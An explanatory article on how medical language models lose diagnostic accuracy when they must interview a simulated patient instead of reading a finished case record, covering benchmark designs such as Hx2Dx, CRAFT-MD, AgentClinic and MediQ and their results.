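# Diagnostic accuracy of medical language models when they must interview the patient

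## What a finished case record tells a model that a patient's first message does not

The diagnostic accuracy of a medical language model is the share of cases in which it names the disease that the patient has. Most published accuracy figures come from tests that give the model a *complete record*, which is a case description written after the consultation, with the history, findings and test results already collected and selected. In an *interactive intake*, a person types a short complaint into a chatbot, and the model must ask for everything else. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 1,000 published cases both ways, and every model was less accurate when it had to conduct the encounter itself.

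### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

A diagnosis usually starts with a complaint, the problem as the patient describes it. The clinician then takes a history, asking how the symptom began and changed and about earlier illnesses, medicines, family, work, travel and habits. A physical examination and tests such as blood cultures or scans may follow, though the order varies. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes the process as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until they judge that they know enough. The working diagnosis is often a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. The clinician reorders the list with each new fact and uses it to choose the next question or test. A clinician who orders a test for a particular disease must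 already have a reason to suspect it.

A finished case record also includes pertinent negatives. A *pertinent negative* is a relevant finding that the clinician looked for and did not find, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes in a patient with a persistent fever. Patients rarely volunteer these because they can't tell which of the symptoms they lack matter.

Evaluators also score a model's answer against a *reference diagnosis*, the one they treat as correct, which is usually the treating team's final diagnosis. Since models often return a list of possible diagnoses, evaluators report *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first *k* entries. A model that placed the right disease third in every case would have a top-1 accuracy of zero and a top-3 accuracy of 100%. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large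 language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 difficult hospital cases. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%.

### One patient, two descriptions

The following case is an invention, made up to show the difference between the two starting points. In its complete record it might read:

> A 47-year-old has had low back pain for six weeks, with night sweats. Two months ago the patient ate unpasteurised cheese on a trip abroad. There has been no injury, no leg weakness and no difficulty passing urine. The lower spine is tender. A blood culture has grown *Brucella*.

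Brucellosis is an infection with the bacterium *Brucella*, which people catch from infected animals or their raw milk, and it can spread to the spine. A patient with spinal brucellosis might begin by telling a chatbot "my back has been killing me for weeks", without mentioning animals or raw milk.

The last sentence of the record nearly gives the diagnosis. A reader who knows only that *Brucella* causes brucellosis can answer correctly without weighing anything before it. But blood cultures are not routine for back pain, so a clinician had to suspect infection before ordering one, probably because of the night sweats. Someone had to ask about the sweats, which the patient may have blamed on a warm bedroom, and then about travel and food, which the patient had no reason to connect with a sore back. The record includes the three negatives because a clinician asked about injury, weakness and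 urination, since a fracture or pressure on the nerves would have called for a different response. Ravenda and colleagues write that models in most evaluations get cases in which clinicians have already taken the history, picked out the relevant positives and negatives, and ordered the right tests.

A person who writes up a case after the diagnosis chooses what to include knowing how the case ended. The record mentions the cheese the patient ate but leaves out the new mattress and the weekend of gardening, which the patient may have mentioned first and at greater length. Notes from the first ten minutes of the same consultation might well include the mattress and not the cheese. The presence of a detail in the finished record is therefore a hint that it matters, in addition to the information the detail provides.

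The first message rules out almost nothing, since it fits a strained muscle, a slipped disc, a fracture, an infection or a cancer that has spread to bone. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) observes that patients typically report only their main symptom and leave out its timing, its context, their medical history and their medicines. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between such a message and a clinically usable problem the "preformulation gap". One of its physician-written examples opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The patient has diabetes treated with insulin, has skipped a dose and is breathing abnormally, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency. The message omits all of this and offers a harmless explanation. A complete record of the same patient would leave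 out the suggestion of food poisoning, or include it only after someone had shown it to be wrong.

After the patient's first message, the diagnosis depends on what the examiner asks. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two interviews of the same patient, who reports a headache that has lasted about three weeks. In one, the examiner asks about scalp tenderness, pain on chewing and changes in vision, and diagnoses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. In the other, the examiner asks about stress, screen time and hydration, and diagnoses tension headache. Each diagnosis is reasonable given the answers the examiner obtained.

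### Tests that start from a record

Examination questions are the simplest record-based test. Chouayfati and colleagues point out that each question contains everything a candidate with enough knowledge needs to answer it. Models now do so well on these questions that the scores barely distinguish one strong model from another. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Brodeur as saying of such multiple-choice tests that "we can't track progress anymore because we're already at the ceiling". García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues gave Spain's January 2026 entrance examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy to 12 configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models (*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly, and all 12 were right on 80.7% of the 828 questions with complete data.

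The Spanish results also give a reason not to interpret a model's exam score in the same way as a human candidate's. The difficulty of questions for people was only moderately correlated with their difficulty for models (a rank correlation of 0.40). Human candidates also reach a specialty examination after years of training that includes questioning patients, so an examining board can reasonably assume they have that skill without testing it, but the same assumption can't be made about a model.

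Written vignettes are longer summaries that someone has composed or edited for teaching or testing. Brodeur and colleagues used six that had never been public, each with history, examination findings and test results. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians with ordinary reference sources in an earlier study, but with only six cases the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers also used 20 teaching cases that arrive in four instalments: the first presentation, the review of symptoms, the examination and the test results. This is closer to how a consultation unfolds, but the case writer still chooses the questions, because each instalment arrives regardless of what the model would have asked.

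Published hospital cases are the most prestigious test material. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has printed the case conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923, and Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, turned 7,102 of them into a set of tests called CPC-Bench. For the diagnostic task, the model reads the opening presentation of a case and returns a ranked list of ten diagnoses. Follow-up testing comes later in the published article, so the opening of a case like the constructed one could well leave out the culture result, but it would still include the cheese. Buckley and colleagues describe the conferences as "highly curated and information dense", written to display an idealised process of expert reasoning, and biased towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. Publication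 is therefore a clue in itself, because it makes ranking unusual explanations high a good policy, which it would not be for most people with a sore back.

Ordinary hospital notes contain much less hindsight than published cases. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues compared a later OpenAI model, o1, with two attending physicians on 79 randomly selected cases from a Boston emergency department. The model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases at triage, 69.6% at the emergency physician's assessment and 79.7% at admission. The better of the two physicians did so in 54.4%, 60.8% and 75.9%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports the headline comparison as 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. The staff who wrote the triage notes did not yet know how the cases would end, so these figures are better evidence about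 early, uncertain diagnosis than any score on a published case. But as Smithsonian Magazine noted, the model worked from written documentation alone. Hospital staff had already met the patients, asked questions and decided what to write down.

Even when models are tested on written case records, their accuracy depends heavily on how much of the record they see. Buckley and colleagues divided 377 published cases into successive events, such as the months at home before admission, and released them one at a time. OpenAI's o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases after the first event, and its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points by the fifth. The older GPT-4o started at 24% and gained 15 points. Arya Rao, who led another stepwise evaluation, said in an account from Mass General Brigham that models name the final diagnosis well "once the data is complete" but struggle at the open-ended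 start of a case. All the models in that evaluation failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

Wong and colleagues tested how much each part of a record contributes to diagnostic accuracy. They deleted one category of information at a time from examination-style and journal cases and asked Llama 3.3-70B, an open model, for a diagnosis. Top-1 accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory findings, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms, 7.1 without the physical examination, 3.2 without social history and 1.1 without past medical history. In a similar experiment, Buckley and colleagues removed the key normal findings (pertinent negatives), and top-1 accuracy dropped by only about 2–3% on average.

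Deletion experiments are weak evidence about how useful a question is when someone has to decide whether to ask it, so they do not show that a model can skip the social history and the negatives. They measure what a fact adds to a record that contains all the others, including results that clinicians obtained because of that fact. In the constructed case, deleting the cheese from the finished record does not change the diagnosis, because the culture result is still there. Before the culture exists, however, the cheese is one of the main reasons to order it.

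### How much of the diagnosis comes from the history

*Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975) is the classic attempt to measure what each successive stage contributes to a diagnosis. Physicians in a British general medical clinic filled in a form for each new patient. They read the general practitioner's referral letter and wrote down the diagnosis in it. After taking the history, they recorded up to three possible diagnoses and divided ten points of confidence among them, and they did the same again after the examination. Two months later the investigators compared these entries with the diagnosis then in the patient's notes. They excluded 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, because the referring doctor had already made that diagnosis by measuring it.

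For 66 of the 80 remaining patients, the diagnosis made after the letter and the history agreed with the final one. The physical examination helped to make the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory investigations helped in another seven. After taking the history, the physician had little or no idea of the diagnosis in eight patients. The examination settled two of these cases and laboratory investigations settled one, while the other five patients still had no definite organic diagnosis at the final review.

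This is encouraging for a program that can only converse, because it indicates that in at least one common setting a patient could supply most of the decisive facts in words. A clinician who questioned the back-pain patient well would probably have considered a spinal infection before any blood tests.

The study does not fully support the saying that medical teachers drew from it, that a careful history gives the diagnosis 80% of the time. The figure of 66 covers the referral letter and the history together. In 37 of the 80 patients, the final diagnosis was the same as the referring doctor's, and *A is for aphorism*, a critique of the saying, suggests that it could equally have been "half the diagnosis is in the referral letter". The letter was itself a short finished record, written by a doctor who had already seen the patient. The final diagnosis was also not an independent standard, since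 it came from the same clinic's notes. Because physicians could list three possibilities, agreement may be closer to top-3 than to top-1 accuracy.

The share of patients diagnosed correctly after the history also varies with the kind of patient. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 243 people with chest symptoms, of whom only 41% had a correct diagnosis after the history. Hampton and colleagues warned against applying findings from non-urgent referrals to other situations, and noted that physical signs may matter most in emergencies.

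For language models, the study's most important limit is that a physician asked the questions in all 80 cases. The study is evidence that a skilled interview can bring out most of the information a diagnosis needs. It does not support diagnosing from a patient's first message, or assuming that a model that reads histories well can also take them.

### Matching the test to the use

A record-based test is the right one when the model will receive a record in practice, most clearly when it gives a second opinion on a case that a clinician has already assembled. Buckley and colleagues tested this use with CaBot, their diagnostic system, on referral letters for 72 patients whose illnesses remained undiagnosed after extensive investigation. The system named the specific diagnosis or responsible gene for 46 patients (64%) and put the correct diagnosis first for 35 (49%). The result is relevant because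 the system would receive the same kind of input when giving second opinions.

Even so, the contents of the letters need checking. In 46 of the 72 cases, a review of the patient's records had only suggested the reference diagnosis, and no full evaluation had confirmed it. In a group of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, the system named it in eight (31%), about half the overall rate. The overall rate may be the relevant one for a doctor who wants to confirm a suspicion or rank a long list of possible diagnoses, but a doctor who has no idea what is wrong should expect a rate closer to 31%.

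Symptom assessment and history-taking before a visit both need interactive tests. In symptom assessment, a member of the public describes a problem and wants to know what it might be and how urgent it is. In history-taking, a program questions the patient and passes the answers to a clinician. The model has to decide what to ask in both, and *KlinikeBench* (2026), an interactive benchmark, also includes the decision about when the evidence is sufficient. Hua and colleagues argue that a developer who supports such a product with scores from ready-made cases is making a claim about the opening stage of a consultation, which those cases do not test.

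*Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) tests models for use before a doctor's visit, so it assesses whether their questions bring out the symptoms, family history and risk factors that clinicians listed as relevant to each disease. The benchmark excludes very rare diseases and those that a doctor can't reasonably diagnose by consultation alone. Brucellosis would probably be excluded on both grounds. A pre-visit program that interviewed the back-pain patient could still serve its purpose without naming the disease, provided that it recorded the sweats, the trip and the cheese in the notes for the doctor.

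## How a simulated clinical interview is built and run

Medical schools test history-taking with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which a candidate interviews an actor who answers from a script. Interactive evaluations of language models copy this format, but a second language model usually plays the *simulated patient*. Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* that hiring people to play patients is too expensive for the repeated testing that model development needs.

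### The parts of a case

Most designs start with a finished case and break it into parts. Ravenda and colleagues used reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between September 1992 and June 2026. They left out patients who could not speak when they arrived, because a relative would have had to give the history. Examination questions are easier to obtain, but many don't describe a patient who could be interviewed. In *AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025), a language model discards questions about disease mechanisms, general facts and images that the text does not describe, then turns the rest into patient profiles.

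Ravenda and colleagues write a divided case as $(x_0, S, R, d^*)$. The opening complaint, $x_0$, is a single sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. The patient script, $S$, contains what a patient could plausibly report, such as symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and travel. $R$ is the store of test results, which also includes the findings of the physical examination, and $d^*$ is the reference diagnosis. The constructed back-pain case would divide like this:

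| Part | Contents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0$, opening complaint | A 47-year-old with low back pain for six weeks | The model under test |
| $S$, patient script | Night sweats; a trip abroad two months ago; unpasteurised cheese on the trip; no injury; no leg weakness; no difficulty passing urine | The simulated patient |
| $R$, test results | Tender lower spine; blood culture growing *Brucella* | The program that returns results |
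| $d^*$, reference diagnosis | Spinal brucellosis | The grader |

The script can contain only what is in the finished record, so the simulated patient cannot mention details that were left out, such as a new mattress or a weekend of gardening. In this respect a simulated interview is easier than a real one, because the clinician who wrote the record has already removed most of the distractions.

At each turn, the model under test takes one of three actions. It can ask the patient a question, request an examination or test, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the encounter. In the notation of Ravenda and colleagues, these are ASK($q$), TEST($r$) and FINAL_DIAGNOSIS($\hat{d}$). The simulated patient answers a question from $S$, and a separate program looks up a requested test in $R$. If $a_t$ is the action at turn $t$ and $o_t$ is the reply, the model chooses its next action from the history

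$$h_t = (x_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t).$$

The history contains exactly what the model has asked and learned so far, so two models that start from the same sentence can have quite different evidence after three or four turns.

When the model gives its diagnosis $\hat{d}$, the grader compares it with $d^*$. In this benchmark, the grader is a language model that marks each diagnosis correct, partially correct or incorrect. A partially correct diagnosis identifies the right category of disease or mechanism but is less specific than the reference, and Ravenda and colleagues count it as a success in their main results. Under this rule, "spinal infection" would probably pass as a diagnosis of the back-pain patient, but it might well fail under a grader that only decides whether two names describe the same disease.

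The last part is a limit on turns, which this benchmark sets at 50 questions and requests. Without it, a model could keep ordering tests until one came back positive.

The evaluator also uses the same division for the static setting, putting $x_0$, $S$ and $R$ into one prompt and asking for a diagnosis. The model therefore receives all the evidence it could have obtained by asking.

### One patient, two interviews

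Suppose a model receives the opening complaint and first asks about fever or sweating. The patient reports waking up drenched at night. Infection is now more likely, so on the second turn the model asks about recent travel and learns of the trip abroad. The patient doesn't mention food because the model didn't ask about it. On the third turn the model asks about unpasteurised milk or cheese, and the patient remembers the cheese.

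On the fourth turn, the model requests an examination of the back, which shows that the lower spine is tender. On the fifth, it requests a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the spine, a sensible step when infection is possible, but the record contains no scan, so the reply is "unavailable". On the sixth, it orders a blood culture, which shows growth of *Brucella*. On the seventh, it diagnoses spinal brucellosis, and the grader marks the answer correct.

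A second model starts from the same sentence and asks whether there has been an injury, and the patient says no. It then asks about leg weakness and difficulty passing urine, and the patient denies both. On the third turn it diagnoses muscle strain, which the grader marks incorrect. Both questions were good, and muscle strain is a reasonable explanation of the information the model had, but it stopped too early, before asking anything that could have revealed an infection.

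The transcripts can also be used to measure *evidence coverage*, the share of a case's relevant facts that the model obtained. The back-pain case has eight facts beyond the opening complaint. The first model obtained five (63%) and the second obtained three (38%). The first model reached the correct diagnosis after an incomplete interview, since it never asked about injury, weakness or urination. Coverage gives every fact equal weight, although the night sweats were far more useful for the diagnosis than the absence of an injury.

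### The designs of 2024

Liao and colleagues built their state-aware patient simulator to control what the patient reveals. A *state tracker* first sorts each message from the model under test into one of ten types. A *memory bank* then supplies the relevant part of the record, and a *response generator* writes the reply. The patient answers a specific question if the record contains the answer, and responds to a vague question by asking the model to be more specific. If the record has nothing on the subject, the patient answers no. This last rule keeps the conversation moving, but it can create pertinent negatives that no clinician established, such as when a patient denies weight loss because the record doesn't mention it.

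Liao and colleagues tested seven models on 50 hospital cases, each with the right diagnosis and four similar diseases as answer options. GPT-4 did best, choosing correctly in 64% of cases after obtaining about 39% of the patient's information. That score is probably too high, because the investigators found that the patient information directly contained the diagnosis. On 150 examination cases, which required more reasoning, GPT-4 chose correctly in 53% and obtained 34% of the information.

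*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues; preprint May 2024, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026) uses a separate program, the "measurement agent", to return examination findings and test results. A "moderator" grades the diagnosis, which the model writes in its own words. On 215 cases adapted from US medical licensing exam questions, with 20 turns per case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 62.1% of cases, GPT-4 in 51.6% and Llama 2 70B-chat in 4.5%. The models' scores on the original exam questions only weakly predicted these results.

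Schmidgall and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy can fall to less than a tenth of its original level. That figure is a poor measure of how much accuracy a model loses by having to ask for its own evidence, because the original questions came with answer options and the simulated encounters did not. They also read a sample of GPT-4's interviews by hand and found that evidence coverage averaged 67%, rising to 72% when the diagnosis was correct and falling to 63% when it was wrong. Coverage was expected to be higher for correct diagnoses, but the difference is small enough to suggest that which facts a model obtains matters as well as how many.

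The third design, *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, June 2024), lets the model decide at each turn whether it knows enough to answer. The paper calls the decision not to answer yet *abstention*. The simulated patient breaks the record into single facts and returns at most two that answer the model's question. Restricting the patient to selecting facts made it more reliable. When GPT-3.5 played the patient under this restriction, the record supported 89.1% of its statements, compared with 55.9% when it answered freely from the record.

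Li and colleagues' main finding was that models became less accurate when they were allowed to ask questions. On examination cases, GPT-3.5 answered 55.8% correctly with the full record and 45.6% with only the patient's age, sex and complaint. When it was given the same brief opening and told it could ask for more, its accuracy fell to 42.2%. Across all the models tested, the average relative drop was 11.3%. In most cases the models asked nothing, and when they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that the record did not contain.

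Li and colleagues then added a separate step in which the model explained its confidence and rated it on a five-point scale. It did this three times and kept asking questions while the average rating was below a threshold. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 50.2%, higher than with no questions but lower than with the full record. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed repeated questions from the original interviews and rewrote the answers as a paragraph, which raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points without adding any facts. Part of the original loss therefore came from the model's difficulty in using a dialogue. These models are now old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks still use the designs.

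### Fresh cases and scores for the interview itself

Examination questions and published cases may be in a model's training data, so a model could recognise a case instead of diagnosing it. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating new patients for each test. Its program picks a disease from a database linking diseases to symptoms, retrieves an encyclopedia passage about the disease, and has a language model write a matching patient profile. Fifteen models each interviewed five sets of 300 patients, with at most 15 turns per interview. Accuracy ranged from 48.3% for Qwen2.5-7B to 72.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

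ClinDEF also scores the interview itself. It records how many turns a model used and how many positive and negative findings it obtained, and a panel of five language models rates seven aspects of the interview, including the completeness of the history and the handling of uncertainty. No model scored above 3.8 out of 10 for the completeness of the history it took. Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on this measure but was the least accurate of the fifteen models, so a fuller history did not guarantee a better diagnosis.

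A weakness of generated patients is that their symptoms come from a reference description of the disease, whereas real patients often have only some of the typical symptoms and several unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues accept that real cases remain the gold standard. They checked whether the results depended on which model played the patient and supplied the test results. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the ranking of the tested models nearly unchanged, with rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.96. This is good evidence for using ClinDEF to compare models, though all their scores could still rise or fall when the simulator changes.

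In *MedConsultBench*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) based their standard for a good interview on 35,792 online consultations from 17 clinical departments. They broke the cases into "atomic information units", each a minimal statement such as "fever for 3 days". For every diagnosis, they defined a set of at most 12 units that a doctor would normally need to support it or rule it out. The benchmark measures how much of this set a model obtains before giving a diagnosis, and how many less useful facts it collects. If doctors asked about one subject before another in at least 80% of the consultations that included both, a model also loses marks for reversing the order.

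The simulated patient in MedConsultBench is based on the same data. It matches each question to the nearest of 100 question types that doctors used and reveals only the facts attached to that type. This makes the patient predictable, but it could penalise a model for asking an unusual but correct question. For example, if few doctors in the consultations asked about raw milk, the back-pain patient might deflect that question, even though it was the most important one.

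MedConsultBench covers treatment and the patient's follow-up questions as well as diagnosis, using 22 measures in all. Qiao and colleagues tested 19 models and found that many correct diagnoses came with incomplete questioning or unsafe prescriptions. The models generally did worst on the follow-up questions, where they had to adjust a treatment plan to new information from the patient.

### Design choices that change the score

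One of these choices is how much the patient volunteers. In the benchmark by Ravenda and colleagues, the patient answers only the question asked, briefly and in everyday language. They reason that a talkative patient would turn the interview back into a static test, since a model could say "tell me more" and receive most of the script. The model that plays the patient also affects how much the patient reveals. With GPT-4 as the doctor, Schmidgall and colleagues found an accuracy of 52% when GPT-4 played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. As the patient, GPT-4 tended to add details, while GPT-3.5 more often repeated the question back. The 52% score is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so the gaps of 4 and 6 points are suggestive but not conclusive.

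Evaluators must also decide what to return when a model requests a test that the original clinicians never did. Ravenda and colleagues return "unavailable", as in the MRI request above, so that every result comes from a real patient. However, these replies also reveal what the original clinicians did and did not investigate. A model that takes a different but equally sensible route to the diagnosis may also get no results for the tests it requests.

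ClinDEF instead has a language model write a plausible result that fits the disease. The MRI request would probably have returned a description of an infected spine, and the model being tested could have made progress without the culture. But a result written to fit the diagnosis may point to it more clearly than a real scan would. Oh and colleagues' program fills gaps in the patient's history with plausible invented details, as long as they don't change the correct answer. It never invents test results, because many of the questions are about which test to order.

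Answer options make a test easier because they allow guessing and can suggest what to ask. Li and colleagues measured guessing by giving models the question and its four options with no information about the patient. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 36.7% of the examination cases, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. MediQ shows the model the options from the start, so a list containing brucellosis, muscle strain and a slipped disc could prompt it to ask about raw milk. AutoMedic removes this hint by showing the options only after the interview.

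A free-text diagnosis removes both advantages. Schmidgall and colleagues also adapted 120 image-based challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which the journal's readers answer by choosing from a list. The models had to answer without the list. About 60% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses were among the listed options, and a multiple-choice version would have ruled out the other 40%.

The rule for ending the interview can matter more than any of these. When Schmidgall and colleagues varied the turn cap for GPT-4, its accuracy rose from 25% with 10 turns to 38% with 15 and 52% with 20, then fell to 48% with 25 and 43% with 30. Accuracy was lower under the short caps partly because the model ran out of turns without giving a diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that it declined beyond 20 turns because longer transcripts are harder to handle. Benchmarks also differ in how they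 treat a model that reaches the cap. Ravenda and colleagues make it give a diagnosis from what it has learned, while ClinDEF records a failure.

To study questioning alone, researchers can take the stopping decision away from the model that asks the questions. *ALFA* (2025) reuses MediQ but has one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, decide when to stop and choose the final answer in every interview. Only the model that writes the questions changes, so a difference in accuracy should reflect the quality of the questions. This setup is a weaker test of a medical chatbot, which would have to ask, stop and diagnose by itself.

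Scores from the same benchmark are not always comparable either, because later users change its settings. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, includes AgentClinic with a default of 20 turns and a yes-or-no grader. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* also allows 20 turns, but uses GPT-4o-mini as the patient, the source of test results and the grader, whereas Schmidgall and colleagues used GPT-4 as the patient in their main comparison.

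## How accuracy changes when the model must ask for the evidence

Ravenda and colleagues use the term *gathering loss* for the accuracy that a model loses because it has to collect the evidence itself. It equals the model's accuracy in the *static setting*, where one prompt contains the whole case, minus its accuracy in the *conversational setting*, where the model must obtain the case through questions and test requests. For a model $m$,

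$$\Delta_m = \mathrm{Acc}_m^{\text{static}} - \mathrm{Acc}_m^{\text{conv}}.$$

Most models tested have lost about 15 to 40 percentage points of accuracy when they had to ask for the evidence instead of being given it. The size of the loss depends on the model, the cases, and how closely the evaluators matched the two settings.

### Why the cases, evidence and grader must match

The difference between a model's accuracy on static prompts and its accuracy in conversation measures the effect of having to gather evidence only if nothing else changes between the settings. If the cases differ, one set may be harder. A model can also do badly in conversation, even if it asks good questions, when the available evidence differs. In the constructed back-pain case, for example, a model given the blood culture result in a static prompt would have a large advantage over one that could not order the culture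 in conversation.

How strictly the diagnoses are graded matters just as much. On the same 1,000 conversations, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 Flash scores 54.4% if partially correct diagnoses count as successes and 36.6% if they do not. An evaluator who graded the static answers leniently and the conversations strictly would therefore find a loss of almost 18 points even if the model gave the same diagnoses in both.

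With matched settings, each case gives a pair of results. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 invented cases in both settings:

| | Right in conversation | Wrong in conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the full record | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Wrong from the full record | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy falls by 30 percentage points, from 80% when the model is given the record to 50% when it must interview the patient. Of the 100 cases, the model gets 45 right both ways and 15 wrong both ways, so these don't affect the difference. It solves 35 cases only with the record and 5 only in conversation, a net loss of 30 cases.

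The full record contains everything that the conversation could reveal, but it also contains findings that point towards other diseases. A model that asks a few well-chosen questions may never come across those findings, which could explain those five cases. Models can also answer differently on a second run, so some cases will switch by chance.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 40 cases whose result changed, 35 for the worse and 5 for the better. If the setting made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so the cases would split roughly 20 to 20, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 5 would be about 1.4 in a million. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the fall in accuracy, although the test can't identify the cause. The size of the fall is less certain. With 100 cases, its 95% confidence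 interval runs from about 19 to 41 percentage points. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, it would run from about 27 to 33.

### Losses on examination cases

Johri, Jeong and colleagues published an early large comparison, *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They introduced CRAFT-MD, a test that turns short written vignettes into interviews with a simulated patient. They took 1,800 vignettes from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, covering 12 specialties, and added 200 about skin disease. Dermatologists wrote half of the skin cases for the study, so no model could have seen them in training. Each model interviewed every patient five times, for a total of 10,000 conversations per model.

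The researchers ran both settings with four answer options and again with a free-text diagnosis. In the table, losses are in percentage points and all other figures are percentages.

| Model | Vignette, with options | Conversation, with options | Loss | Vignette, free text | Conversation, free text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 62.7 | 19.3 | 48.6 | 26.4 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 | 46.7 | 19.0 | 37.5 | 16.9 | 20.6 |
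| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7 | 42.6 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 6.6 | 15.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5 | 31.9 | 7.6 | 16.9 | 6.6 | 10.3 |

Every model lost accuracy in both the multiple-choice and free-text formats. GPT-4 lost a similar number of percentage points in each, but this was almost half of its free-text accuracy and about a quarter of its multiple-choice accuracy. LLaMA-2-7b started only 14.5 points above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so its small loss doesn't show that it interviews well.

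The table also shows that comparing conversational scores with multiple-choice scores exaggerates the loss from having to ask for evidence. GPT-4 scored 82.0% on vignettes with options and 26.4% in free-text conversations, but 33.4 points of that 55.6-point gap come from removing the options. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, found a similar effect in newer models, whose accuracy on written cases fell by 10 to 26 points without the options. They conclude that conversational scores should be compared with open-ended answers to the same written cases, never with multiple-choice scores.

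CRAFT-MD's two settings did not provide quite the same evidence. Some vignettes included examination findings and laboratory results, but the interview instructions listed only age, sex, symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and, if necessary, family history. A model that followed them could miss a decisive laboratory value, so the drop in accuracy probably overstates the effect of poor questioning. Some vignettes also fitted several diagnoses once the answer options were removed. This lowers free-text scores in both settings, so it affects the difference between them less than the scores themselves.

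Johri and colleagues also compared two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. With answer options, the newer version scored 19.6 points higher than the older one on vignettes but only 9.5 points higher in conversation. In free text, it scored 4.8 points higher on vignettes but 1.5 points lower in conversation. A developer who tracked only vignette scores would have missed this slight decline.

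Those models are now several generations old, but newer models also lose accuracy when they must interview the patient. Mohamed and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them released between 2024 and early 2026, on 1,387 cases from examination collections and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They converted every case into a standard record with 24 fields. In the static setting, the model read this record. In the conversational setting, it had up to 20 turns with a simulated patient who answered from the record. The model also started the conversation with a brief extract from the chart, which should have made its task easier.

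The drop in accuracy ranged from 13.4 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 39.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate model both when reading the record (72.0%) and when conducting the interview (41.9%), but the order of the models below it changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than the medical model HuatuoGPT when reading the record (63.5% against 60.6%), but considerably worse when conducting the interview (24.7% against 35.9%).

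Phi-4's small loss should be interpreted as cautiously as LLaMA-2-7b's. Phi-4 diagnosed only 33.2% of cases from the record, so it could not have lost 39 points. A low gathering loss is a good result only when conversational accuracy is also high.

### Losses on published hospital cases

Hx2Dx, the benchmark by Ravenda and colleagues, matches the two settings more closely than CRAFT-MD does, since the model can request everything in the static prompt during the conversation and the same grader marks both answers. The results for the 1,000 cases are as follows, with the last column showing conversational accuracy as a share of static accuracy:

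| Model | Static (%) | Conversational (%) | Gathering loss (points) | Share of accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 36.5 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 36.2 | 52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 41 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 47 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 25.3 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 24.8 | 67 |

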